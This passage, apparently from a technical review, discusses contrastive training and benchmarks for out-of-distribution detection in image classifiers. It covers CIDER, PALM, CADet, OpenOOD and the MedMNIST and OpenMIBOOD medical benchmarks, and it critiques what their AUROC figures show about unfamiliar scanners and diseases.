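$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

The first loss matches different images of a class, and the second matches only copies of the same image. For $m$ classes of $n$ images each, and enough features, they prove that every best arrangement has one cosine similarity for all pairs within a class and another for all pairs from different classes:

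$$\text{within}=1-\delta^2\frac{mn}{mn-1},\qquad \text{between}=-\frac{1}{m-1}+\delta^2\frac{m(n-1)}{(m-1)(mn-1)}$$

The number $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far each class spreads out. With two classes of two images, a $\delta$ of 0 gives a similarity of 1 within a class and −1 between classes, which is complete collapse. At 0.5 the similarities are 0.67 and −0.83. At 1 they are both −0.33, so the arrangement no longer reflects the classes.

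Adding a little of the second loss may not prevent collapse. The best $\delta$ can be found by substituting the two similarities into the loss. For ten classes of 50 images, with one copy of each image, collapse gives the lowest loss at a temperature of 0.5 until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.56. At a temperature of 0.1, an $\alpha$ of about 0.02 is enough to prevent collapse. A low temperature makes the loss separate the most similar images most strongly, and in a collapsed class those are the other members of the class.

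This result describes the training images. On new images, the outcome also depends on which of several equally good solutions training finds. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves, for a simplified model, that the supervised loss can reach its minimum without collapse on new images. But the minimum-loss solution with the smallest weights does collapse, and no linear classifier can then identify subclasses better than chance. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, converged to collapsed solutions. Lee and colleagues object that the analysis concerns a version of the loss that practitioners rarely use.

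### Shaping the features for detection

One way to avoid collapse is to leave out the labels. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) trains by instance discrimination, scales the encoder's features to length 1 and fits a single Gaussian to those of all the training images. The OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance to the Gaussian's centre. With CIFAR-10 as familiar and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the AUROC was 90.6%, the same as for their cross-entropy network. Keshtmand and colleagues' 78.4% with MoCo on this pair therefore probably did understate what instance discrimination can do. But on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult for ImageNet detectors, SSD's AUROC was only 45.2%, compared with 75.5% for the cross-entropy network.

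SSD+, a variant that uses the supervised contrastive loss, reached 93.4% on the first pair, slightly above the 92.9% of Winkens and colleagues' much wider network. On the reverse pair, Mahalanobis distance gave 72.1%. Sehwag and colleagues matched the earlier 78.3% only by training a small classifier on the features and using its softmax probabilities.

Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that supervised contrastive training leaves the classes too close together. Their method, CIDER, represents each class $c$ by a prototype $\mu_c$, a running average of the projected features $z$ of its images, scaled to length 1. It combines two losses:

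$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(z_i^{\top}\mu_{c(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_i^{\top}\mu_j/\tau)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\log\Big(\sum_{k\neq c}\frac{e^{\mu_c^{\top}\mu_k/\tau}}{C-1}\Big)$$

The compactness loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$, pulls each image towards the prototype of its own class, $c(i)$. The dispersion loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$, pushes the $C$ prototypes apart.

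Ming and colleagues reason that OOD images tend to fall between familiar classes, as a fox might fall between cats and dogs. If two prototypes are 60 degrees apart, an image halfway between them is 30 degrees from each. If they are 90 degrees apart, the image is 45 degrees from each and easier to tell from a familiar image. On CIFAR-10, CIDER widened the average angle between prototypes from 75.5 to 87.5 degrees. The average angle between a familiar image and its own prototype hardly changed, going from 22.1 to 21.4 degrees.

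With CIFAR-100 as familiar and five other image sets as OOD, CIDER had an average FPR@95 (the share of OOD images accepted as familiar) of 46.9%, compared with 60.2% for ordinary supervised contrastive training. Both used the same nearest-neighbour score. The dispersion loss raised the AUROC from 85.8% to 96.3% on one set of scenes but lowered it from 79.6% to 73.4% on another.

A single prototype can also misrepresent a varied class. Suppose a skin condition looks different on light and dark skin, and the two groups of images lie 60 degrees apart. Their shared prototype lies halfway between, where there may be no familiar images at all, yet an OOD image at that point would look perfectly typical. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore give each class $K$ prototypes. Their method, PALM, calculates the probability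 of class $c$ as

$$p(c\mid z)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^c\exp(z^{\top}\mu_k^c/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^j\exp(z^{\top}\mu_k^j/\tau)}$$

The weights $w_k^c$ depend on how close the image is to each prototype, so training can pull the two groups towards different points. A second loss draws the prototypes of each class together and separates them from those of other classes. PALM's average AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset was 93.8%.

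Seifi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, in *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning*, add OOD examples to the training. One of their terms is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{N_O}\sum_{i=1}^{N_O}\log\sum_{j=1}^{N_I}\exp(z_i^{O\top}z_j^{I}/\tau)$$

where $z^O$ and $z^I$ are the projected features of the $N_O$ OOD and $N_I$ familiar images. The loss falls as the two groups move apart, and it does not require the OOD images to resemble one another. A similar term pushes OOD features away from the class prototypes. If no OOD images are available, Seifi and colleagues make substitutes by mixing the features of an image with those of the most similar image from another class.

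With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, the average FPR@95 (the share of OOD images accepted) was 14.5% without OOD examples, 12.0% with real texture photographs and 13.5% with mixed features. The method did worse than cross-entropy training on the harder task of CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where its AUROC was 73.1% with mixed features and 71.0% with real textures, compared with 79.2% for cross-entropy. Pushing textures away evidently did not teach the encoder to separate similar objects.

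### Agreement among an image's own copies

None of these rearrangements can restore a property that the augmentations have removed. Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *CADet*, instead use augmentations again at test time. They make 50 altered copies of the test image and compute two averages. The first, $m_{\text{in}}$, is the similarity of the copies to one another. The second, $m_{\text{out}}$, is their similarity to altered copies of 300 familiar images. With the sign reversed, the OOD score is

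$$s(x)=-\left(m_{\text{in}}(x)+\gamma\, m_{\text{out}}(x)\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ gives both parts the same variance on familiar images. Training rewarded the encoder for matching copies of familiar images, so Guille-Escuret and colleagues expected copies of unfamiliar images to match less closely.

Augmented copies of the same image were almost as similar to each other for new classes as for familiar ones. The average $m_{\text{in}}$ was 0.972 for ImageNet photographs, 0.967 for plants outside the ImageNet categories and 0.969 for ImageNet-O, with gaps of at most about half a standard deviation. The encoder had apparently learned to ignore crops and flips even on unfamiliar objects. Similarity to other images separated the new classes somewhat better, with averages of 0.321, 0.296 and 0.275, respectively. CADet's AUROC was 83.4% on the plants and 82.3% on ImageNet-O.

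Agreement worked much better on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to make a classifier fail. The average $m_{\text{in}}$ fell to about 0.95, roughly two standard deviations below normal, and the AUROC averaged 96.1%. By contrast, a new laboratory's stain could leave agreement high even on a slide that the classifier misreads, because CADet's test copies differ only in cropping and flipping, and the stain colours them all alike.

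## What the benchmarks measure

Most of the detection results so far come from one kind of test. As *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes it, a researcher treats one dataset as in-distribution and others as OOD. The network learns from the first dataset's training images. The detector then scores that dataset's held-out test images and images from the other datasets, and the AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups.

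This design labels each image as familiar or unfamiliar by the dataset it came from, so nobody has to inspect the images. But a detector can then score well by picking up any difference between the datasets, including irrelevant ones. Zhang and colleagues excluded two widely used OOD sets from OpenOOD v1.5 because their images contain obvious artefacts that make them trivial to detect.

The opposite error is an image labeled OOD that shows a familiar class. For their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang's group removed 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and 1,305 from Places365, a set of scenes. If a tenth of the OOD images belonged to familiar classes, even a perfect detector would average an AUROC of only about 95%, because it could do no better than chance on that tenth.

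### How close are two datasets?

The choice of datasets largely determines the result. The method of Winkens and colleagues had an AUROC of 78.3% on one pair of datasets and 99.5% on another. Difficulty also varies within a pair. CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs, which resemble the leopards in CIFAR-100, but nothing that resembles CIFAR-100's oak trees or oranges. A single AUROC for the pair averages over the easy and hard cases.

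Winkens and colleagues proposed the confusion log probability (CLP) to measure how difficult an out-of-distribution detection task is. They rejected two earlier measures. One compares the number of classes in training and testing but ignores how similar the classes look. The other compares images pixel by pixel, so it detects similarity only between nearly identical images.

To compute CLP, a researcher merges the familiar and OOD datasets and trains several classifiers to recognise all the classes in both. Winkens and colleagues used five. The probability of class $k$ for an image $x$, averaged over $M$ classifiers, is

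$$\bar p(k\mid x)=\frac{p_1(k\mid x)+\dots+p_M(k\mid x)}{M}$$

For $n$ held-out OOD images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the set $F$ of familiar classes,

$$\mathrm{CLP}=\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\sum_{k\in F}\bar p(k\mid x_i)\right)$$

The inner sum is the total probability that the classifiers wrongly give to the familiar classes. If it averages 10%, the CLP is log 0.1, or about −2.3. If it averages 0.1%, the CLP is about −6.9. A CLP closer to zero means that the OOD images are nearer to the familiar ones. Winkens and colleagues calculated the CLP of each OOD class separately. The last column below converts their figures back to probabilities, assuming they used natural logarithms.

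| Familiar / OOD | CLP, lowest to highest class | Probability given to familiar classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% |

The first two rows use the same datasets with their roles swapped. Their ranges differ because CLP counts only mistakes on OOD images. The OOD classes in the second pair range from very easy ones to one that the classifiers mistake for an in-distribution class almost half the time.

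CLP doesn't fully predict how well a detector will do. The lowest of the three AUROCs, 78.3%, came from the first pair, where no class reaches a confusion of 8%. This may be partly because CIFAR-100 is hard to model. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary classifier was right 95.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 77.3% on CIFAR-100. The classifiers used to compute CLP also have an advantage that no detector has, because they train on the OOD classes.

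The main drawback of confusion log probability (CLP) is that it needs OOD images with class labels, and enough of them to train on. A hospital with that many labelled images of a disease could add the disease to its classifier. CLP can grade an existing benchmark, but it can't predict how difficult a hospital's future unfamiliar images will be. It is also poorly suited to new scanners, because the old and new scanners produce images of the same diseases, and the formula assumes that the two datasets have different classes.

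### OpenOOD

Yang and colleagues built the first version of OpenOOD because researchers tested their methods in different ways, which made comparisons unfair and often inconclusive. They implemented over 30 methods in one codebase. A year later, Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 recent papers and found that their choice of datasets was still inconsistent.

Version 1.5 has four standard benchmarks. ImageNet-1K is the usual ImageNet collection, and ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200 of its categories.

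| Familiar set | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

Every near-OOD group includes a set from the same source as the familiar images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both come from the larger Tiny Images collection. A detector can't separate them by differences in how the images were collected, so it has to rely on what the images show.

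OpenOOD v1.5 also requires the OOD images used for tuning and training to come from different classes than the OOD test images. Some earlier papers had tuned their detectors on the test images themselves, and the first version of OpenOOD had let the OOD training and test classes overlap. Zhang and colleagues write that this overlap silently turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

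The labels "near" and "far" are only a rough guide to how hard a dataset is to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 80.3% on the near-OOD sets, which contain unseen objects, but 77.8% on the far-OOD sets, which include digits and textures.

### Where contrastive methods rank

The contrastive methods in OpenOOD v1.5 include CSI, which treats rotated copies as different images, and CIDER, which pushes class prototypes apart. The table compares these two with three post-hoc scores computed from a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Results are AUROC in percent, averaged over the datasets in each group and over three training runs.

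| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 82.6 | 88.1 |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.2 |
| CSI | 89.5 | 92.0 | – | – |
| CIDER | 90.7 | 94.7 | 80.6 | 90.7 |

On CIFAR-10, CIDER was slightly better than nearest-neighbour scoring on far-OOD images and no better on near-OOD images. On the two benchmarks with more classes, its near-OOD AUROC was well below that of the softmax probability, at 73.1% against 80.3% on CIFAR-100 and 69.0% against 76.0% on ImageNet-1K. Its far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K was higher, at 92.2% against 85.2%.

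NPOS, which like CIDER trains an encoder without a final classifier, shows the same pattern on ImageNet-200. Its far-OOD AUROC of 94.5% was the highest of any method there, but its near-OOD AUROC was only 79.4%. These results fit poorly with the original argument for contrastive training, which was that it would help most on near-OOD images. They fit better with Keshtmand and colleagues' view that instance discrimination suits far-OOD detection, although CIDER and NPOS are different methods from theirs.

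CSI also lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar images, from 95.1% to 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.3% to 61.6% on CIFAR-100. A hospital could hardly accept that loss in exchange for better detection, and on CIFAR-100 detection was worse too, with a far-OOD AUROC of 66.3%.

These results don't establish how well contrastive training can work, because the comparison leaves out Winkens and colleagues' method and uses a much smaller network than theirs on the CIFAR sets. Zhang and colleagues also lacked the computing power to train CSI and NPOS on ImageNet-1K. They suspect that training-based methods need larger networks or longer training to do well on large datasets. On CIFAR-10, two training methods without a contrastive loss beat every post-hoc score. One of them, which trains the network to predict rotations, reached 92.7% on near-OOD images.

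No method performed best on every benchmark. ASH, a post-hoc method that alters a trained network's activations, had the highest AUROC on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, at 95.7%, but reached only 78.5% on those for CIFAR-10. AUROC also doesn't measure practical drawbacks. Nearest-neighbour scoring and CIDER have to store features of the training images, and Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers might exploit stored features to breach privacy, which is a greater concern with patients' scans than with photographs of objects such as cars.

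OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers 40 methods on six benchmarks. Researchers still report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. For example, *RankOOD* (2026), which detects OOD images from class rankings, separates them when comparing its method with 35 others.

### Adding familiar objects that look different

The remaining two benchmarks test what Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection. They add covariate-shifted images to the in-distribution test sets of ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. Some have corruptions such as blur, some show the objects in another style, and some come from a later attempt to recreate ImageNet. A good detector should accept all of these images and still flag objects from new classes.

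Most methods lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K in this test. The AUROC for softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The AUROC for a mixed group of familiar images is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their size. If half of the familiar images were covariate-shifted, the AUROC for those images alone would be about 46%. The detector would then rate a distorted photograph of a known object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of a new object about 54% of the time.

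Zhang and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a person would still recognise the distorted object. But the classifier often got these images wrong. Its accuracy fell from 76.2% on the ordinary test images to 54.4% on the combined set, so it must have been lower still on the shifted images alone. Many of the flags that count as false alarms in this benchmark would have caught a wrong answer. For a hospital, it would be more useful to count a flag on a shifted image as an error only if the classifier's answer was right.

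Augmenting the training images with AugMix helped somewhat. Combined with a suitable post-hoc score, it gave the best near-OOD result in the full-spectrum test, 69.7%, but the same kinds of detector score far higher when the test includes no shifted images.

### Models that have seen more of the world

Large pretrained models overtook the 2020 contrastive results. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the one that Ren and colleagues tested in 2021 reached 94.4%, 16 points above the 78.3% from Winkens and colleagues.

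Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage on ImageNet-1K. They compared three classifiers with the same network design: one trained only on ImageNet, CLIP with no further training, and a simple linear classifier on top of DINOv2's features. DINOv2 beat the ImageNet-only classifier in every detection test and classified familiar images more accurately. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

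The contrastive loss probably doesn't explain most of this advantage. CLIP trains with one, but DINOv2 had the more consistent gains and builds on DINO, which doesn't use negative pairs. Both models did train on much larger and more varied sets of images.

One objection to the scores is that pretraining data probably includes the classes a network is supposed to flag as "unseen". CIFAR-10 consists of common things such as cats, horses and trucks, and any broad collection of photographs will contain thousands of each. When a pretrained network flags a horse as unseen, horses were absent only from the final stage of its training. OpenOOD v1.5 forbids overlap between OOD training classes and test classes but exempts pretrained models, since nobody could remove every test category from their pretraining data.

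Training on known OOD images can help a method detect similar images of other classes. Outlier exposure, which trains this way, had the best near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100, 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its OOD training images, which resembled one of the near-OOD test sets but shared no classes with it. On the far-OOD sets, which looked quite different from those images, outlier exposure reached 81.4%, and several methods that train without OOD images did better.

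An OOD benchmark is supposed to estimate how a detector will handle inputs that nobody anticipated, and prior exposure to the OOD classes during pretraining weakens that estimate. A rare disease may be missing from the pretraining data, in which case a CIFAR result is little evidence that the detector would recognise the disease as OOD. Using a pretrained network can still be defended as a method, because pretraining doesn't use information about which images will later count as OOD, and a hospital is free to use the same network. If the network can separate horses from familiar animals, it doesn't matter where it learned to do so.

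Winkens and colleagues see an advantage in being able to train on unlabelled images from any source, because removing the outliers from routine scans would take expensive manual work. But a hospital's own archive probably contains some of the rare diseases that the detector should later flag. Including them in contrastive training may help the encoder represent them. If the developer also fits the OOD score to the whole archive, however, those diseases become part of the reference data for normal images.

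### Eleven medical datasets

Bundele and colleagues applied the usual design to medicine on a large scale. They used the 64 × 64 pixel versions of 11 datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images standardised to small sizes. Three contain abdominal CT images seen from different directions. The other eight cover colon tissue, skin lesions, retinal cross-sections, retinal photographs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, blood cells and kidney cells.

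The benchmark covers eight training methods and 11 datasets. For each method, an encoder is trained on one dataset without labels, and that dataset's labels are then used to compute Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix. Each of the other ten datasets serves as out-of-distribution (OOD) data in turn, which gives 11 × 10 = 110 pairs per method. The methods include NNCLR, a contrastive method that also treats an image's nearest neighbours as matches, and ReSSL, which trains a network to preserve the similarities between images.

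The table gives mean AUROC in percent. The first column covers all 110 pairs, with a ResNet-50 trained from random weights. The other two columns come from Bundele and colleagues' appendix and leave out the encoders trained on retinal photographs. ViT-Small is a vision transformer about the same size as the ResNet-50.

| Method | ResNet-50, random start | ResNet-50, ImageNet start | ViT-Small, random start |
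|---|---|---|---|
| NNCLR | 93 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| MoCo v3 | 91 | 91.6 | 95.9 |
| VICReg | 90 | 88.4 | 93.7 |
| SimCLR | 89 | 76.2 | 95.9 |
| DINO | 89 | 87.0 | 91.3 |
| Barlow Twins | 88 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
| ReSSL | 86 | 82.3 | 93.8 |
| BYOL | 85 | 93.7 | 93.5 |

The ranking depends heavily on the starting weights. When the ResNet-50 started from ImageNet weights, SimCLR fell to last place and BYOL rose to joint second. With ViT-Small, SimCLR tied for first. The first column is therefore not a ranking of the training objectives themselves.

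A single dataset can account for much of the difference between two methods' average scores. When trained on skin lesions, BYOL had a mean AUROC of 51.6%, about the same as guessing, while NNCLR had 96.5%. That dataset accounts for almost half of the gap between the two methods in the appendix's averages.

Breast ultrasound, with only 546 training images, gave the most erratic results. From random weights, the mean AUROC ranged from 49.8% for VICReg to 94.3% for DINO. When training started from ImageNet weights, seven of the eight methods exceeded 96%. The out-of-distribution score was fitted to the same 546 images in both cases, so the low results probably came from the encoder, which can't learn much from so few images when it starts from random weights.

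ViT-Small beat ResNet-50 for every method when both started from random weights. This held in a smaller check with images of 224 × 224 pixels, and in another with about 113,000 retinal photographs. But when training started from ImageNet weights, BYOL, NNCLR and VICReg did better with ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage for transformers on ImageNet, so neither type of network is always the better choice.

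Bundele and colleagues found that encoders trained on a mixture of CT images, colon tissue images and chest X-rays detected OOD images better than encoders trained on one dataset in nearly all the comparisons. Combining only the three CT datasets improved classification but usually made detection worse. *Domain Feature Collapse* offers a possible explanation, although its theory concerns supervised training. It suggests that training on only one kind of image does little to make a network encode what kind it is.

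The study can't show whether any of these methods detects OOD images better than ordinary supervised training, because its OOD comparison includes no supervised networks. A supervised network trained with cross-entropy might have separated chest X-rays from blood cells just as well. Bundele and colleagues do include supervised networks when they compare classification accuracy, and there the best self-supervised method was more accurate on seven of the 11 datasets when training started from random weights.

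The larger limitation is the choice of pairs. Only the three CT datasets share both an imaging technique and a body region, and they form six of the 110 pairs. In the other 104, the detector has to flag something like a skin lesion image sent to a chest X-ray model. Hong and colleagues would call this contextual shift, and the records attached to a scan could often reveal it without any neural network. Raising the AUROC on the six CT pairs from 50% to 100% would add only 2.7 points to the overall mean.

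Even the six CT pairs don't involve an unseen disease. All three CT datasets ask for the organ in the image and use the same 11 organs as labels, so only the viewing direction changes. OpenOOD's near-OOD groups keep the source of the images roughly constant and change what the images show. No MedMNIST pair does this, and none changes the hospital while keeping the imaging technique, view and diagnoses fixed. A mean AUROC of 93% is therefore good evidence that a detector can catch an image sent to the wrong model, but very little evidence that it can catch a chest X-ray from another hospital.

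## Images from unfamiliar scanners, stains and hospitals

Testing whether a detector responds to a new scanner requires images of the same body part and the same diagnoses from different machines. No pair of MedMNIST datasets meets that requirement. OpenMIBOOD, a set of benchmarks from Gutbrod and colleagues, meets it in two of its three parts, histology and brain MRI, which include images from scanners not used for the training set.

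### The three benchmarks

Each benchmark has one classifier, the familiar images it learned from, and three groups of test images. Together the benchmarks draw on 14 datasets.

| | Histology | Endoscopy | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's task | Tell dividing cells from look-alikes and other crops | Name the surgical instrument | Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition |
| Familiar images | Breast cancer, one scanner | Gallbladder operations without smoke | T1-weighted scans, seven scanners |
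| Covariate shift | Breast cancer, two other scanners | Medium or heavy smoke | An eighth scanner; T2-weighted scans |
| Near-OOD | Six other cancers, from humans and dogs | Other instruments; pig operations | Stroke; brain tumours; CT |
| Far-OOD | Cervical cells; needle samples of breast tissue | Bowel polyps; cataract surgery | Heart and abdominal MRI |

Gutbrod and colleagues trained all three classifiers with cross-entropy, starting from weights learned on ImageNet or, for the three-dimensional brain scans, on video clips. On familiar test images the classifiers had F1 scores of 81.9%, 80.1% and 73.7%, in the order of the table. Gutbrod and colleagues then computed 24 post-hoc scores from each trained network. Most of these scores have adjustable settings, such as the number of neighbours, and the team chose these settings using held-out images from the near-OOD sets. A hospital with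 no unfamiliar images could not tune its detector this way, so some of the results are probably optimistic.

Gutbrod and colleagues' familiar test sets are small, with 251 crops from five histology slides, 427 frames from a single operation and 181 brain scans. With 251 crops, chance alone can easily move an AUROC near 60% by about two percentage points, so small differences between scores mean little. The true uncertainty is larger because the crops come from only five slides.

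### Features against outputs

Each of the six scores that use only features had a higher average near-OOD AUROC than any of the nine that use only the classifier's outputs. The feature-only scores averaged 66.1% in histology, compared with 55.8% for the output-only scores, 70.7% compared with 49.5% in endoscopy, and 92.1% compared with 52.1% in brain MRI.

One of the six feature-based methods combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers, with weights fitted on OOD examples, and it did far better than the rest in two of the benchmarks. Without it, the averages for feature-based methods fall to 60.9%, 65.4% and 90.6%. These methods still do better on average in every benchmark, but only by about five points in histology.

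The detection methods ranked differently on medical images than on everyday photographs. The table compares near-OOD AUROC (%) on ImageNet-1K with the average over the three medical benchmarks. Residual measures how far an image's features extend in directions where the training features barely vary, and SCALE rescales the network's activations before computing the energy score.

| Score | ImageNet-1K | Medical average |
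|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis ensemble | 54.5 | 96.1 |
| Residual | 48.4 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 55.4 | 78.6 |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 71.1 | 71.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 63.9 |
| SCALE | 81.4 | 59.7 |

Of these six detectors, the maximum softmax probability did best on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD, at 76.0%, and worst on the medical images here, averaging 53.2%.

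Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images have more compact features because they vary less and fall into fewer classes. The standard deviation of pixel intensity averages about 0.15 in their histology and endoscopy images and 0.23 in ImageNet. They leave the precise reasons to future research.

The number of classes also limits the outputs in a more direct way. With two diagnoses, the highest softmax probability is

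$$\max_c p(c\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|\ell_1(x)-\ell_2(x)|}}$$

so it depends on a single number, the difference between the two logits. Rescaling the logits with a temperature, or replacing the top probability with an entropy, leaves the ranking of the images the same. In the brain benchmark, the three scores that do these things have identical AUROCs on every test set. An image can be unfamiliar in many ways that leave the logit difference unchanged, and some changes increase it. On T2-weighted scans the softmax score had an AUROC of 19.4%, which means that the classifier was usually more confident on them than on the T1-weighted scans it had trained on.

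### New scanners in histology

The next table gives AUROC in percent for histology crops of 50 × 50 pixels. The first two columns show breast cancer from each of the two new scanners. The next two show other cancers, neuroendocrine tumours and melanoma, from the same institute, scanner and staining protocol as the training images. The last column averages the five remaining near-OOD sets, which differ from the training images in both cancer type and scanner or stain.

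| Score | New scanner A | New scanner B | Neuroendocrine, same scanner | Melanoma, same scanner | Other cancer, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.7 | 55.0 | 60.2 | 53.7 | 55.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 49.1 | 49.9 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 50.9 |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 56.7 | 59.2 | 63.3 | 50.6 | 63.5 |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 56.9 | 60.3 | 63.7 | 52.5 | 65.3 |
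| Multi-layer ensemble | 98.6 | 99.8 | 71.5 | 73.8 | 99.5 |

Mahalanobis distance on the last features averages 58.60% across the two new scanners, and nearest-neighbour scoring averages 57.97%. At a threshold that catches 95% of crops from the new scanners, either score would also flag 88% of familiar crops, so a laboratory that installed one of these scanners would get almost no warning from either score. The multi-layer ensemble averages 99.19% and would flag only 2% of familiar crops while catching the same 95%.

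The ensemble's advantage comes from the early layers, which respond to colour, edges and fine texture. Each scanner has its own colour response, sharpness and noise, which affect almost every part of the image in the same way. Mahalanobis detectors usually average each filter's response over the whole image, which makes these uniform changes easy to detect.

Suppose a filter's response varies from place to place with a standard deviation of 1, and a new scanner raises it everywhere by 0.2. This change is too small to detect at a single position. But the average over 400 independent positions has a standard deviation of 1/√400 = 0.05, so the same change is four standard deviations. Real crops also differ in their tissue, so averaging helps less than in this example.

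Cells from a different cancer differ mainly in shape and arrangement. The average amount of pink, purple and sharp edge may stay much the same, so the early layers are of little help in detecting the change. Later layers combine information about shape, but cross-entropy training adapts them to recognising dividing cells. The histology classifier was also trained with TrivialAugment, which randomly changes colour, brightness and contrast, among other things, and so encourages the later layers to ignore scanner differences.

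Some of the ensemble's success may come from how it sets its weights. If $d_l^2(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance at layer $l$, logistic regression models the chance that an image is unfamiliar as

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_l\alpha_l\,d_l^2(x)\right)}$$

and finds the offset $b$ and the weights $\alpha_l$ that best separate known familiar images from known OOD ones. The OOD examples apparently came from the near-OOD sets, and five of those seven sets differ from the training images in scanner or stain. Large weights on the early layers therefore suit most of the examples. Crops from the two new scanners were probably not among them, but crops with very similar differences were. Gutbrod and colleagues themselves mark the ensemble's results as potentially misleading.

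The ensemble is much weaker when only the cancer changes, with an AUROC of 71.5% for neuroendocrine tumours and 73.8% for melanoma. It still beats the other scores in the table on both, but to catch 95% of the unfamiliar crops it would have to flag 84% of familiar ones for neuroendocrine tumours and 87% for melanoma. It detects a change in scanner or stain well but a change in tissue poorly. This weakness is not visible in its average near-OOD AUROC of 91.8% in histology, because most near-OOD sets change the scanner or stain as well as the tissue.

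These flags are also hard to judge as right or wrong. The classifier's labels apply to the other cancers and the new scanners too, because a dividing cell in a melanoma, for example, is still a dividing cell. The F1 score of 81.9% covers only the training scanner, so it does not measure how often the classifier misread cells from the others. If it classified them just as well, the ensemble's near-perfect AUROC would mean that it reliably flagged cells the classifier could label correctly.

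The benchmark's clearest example of a change of stain is its set of cervical cells, which a laboratory had coloured with a silver-based stain instead of the usual pink and purple. Mahalanobis distance on the last features reached 93.5% on this set, but the cells, preparation and laboratory also differed, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of the stain.

### Pooling the crops from a slide

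A laboratory receives whole slides, so it can combine the scores of many crops. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar crops both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the AUROC for single crops is $A_1$, then the AUROC for the average of $n$ independent crops is

$$A_n=\Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(A_1)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Slides from the new scanners yielded about 65 crops each. Starting from 58.6% for one crop, the formula gives 75% for ten crops and 96% for 65.

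That is an upper estimate, because crops from one slide share the same patient and preparation. Their scores tend to be correlated, so averaging removes less noise than the formula assumes. A laboratory that wants to know whether its images have changed can still average the scores over a week of slides, which should reveal a shift that a single cell's score would not show.

### A new scanner in brain MRI

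For brain scans, the last features were enough. The table again gives AUROC in percent.

| Score | New scanner | T2-weighted | Stroke | Brain tumour | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 54.5 | 19.4 | 63.3 | 49.3 | 47.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.1 | 63.9 | 58.9 | 56.7 | 99.5 |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 92.6 | 100 | 94.7 | 93.8 | 100 |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 97.6 | 100 | 96.3 | 96.7 | 100 |
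| Multi-layer ensemble | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 100 | 99.9 |

Two differences may explain why the last features worked here but failed in histology. A brain scan covers a whole organ, while a histology crop shows about one cell, so a single score for the scan pools evidence from a much larger area. Gutbrod and colleagues also augmented the brain scans mostly with movement, noise, blur and distortion, which may have left more of each scanner's characteristic contrast in the features. But the result comes from only one withheld scanner, and another scanner might resemble the seven familiar ones more closely.

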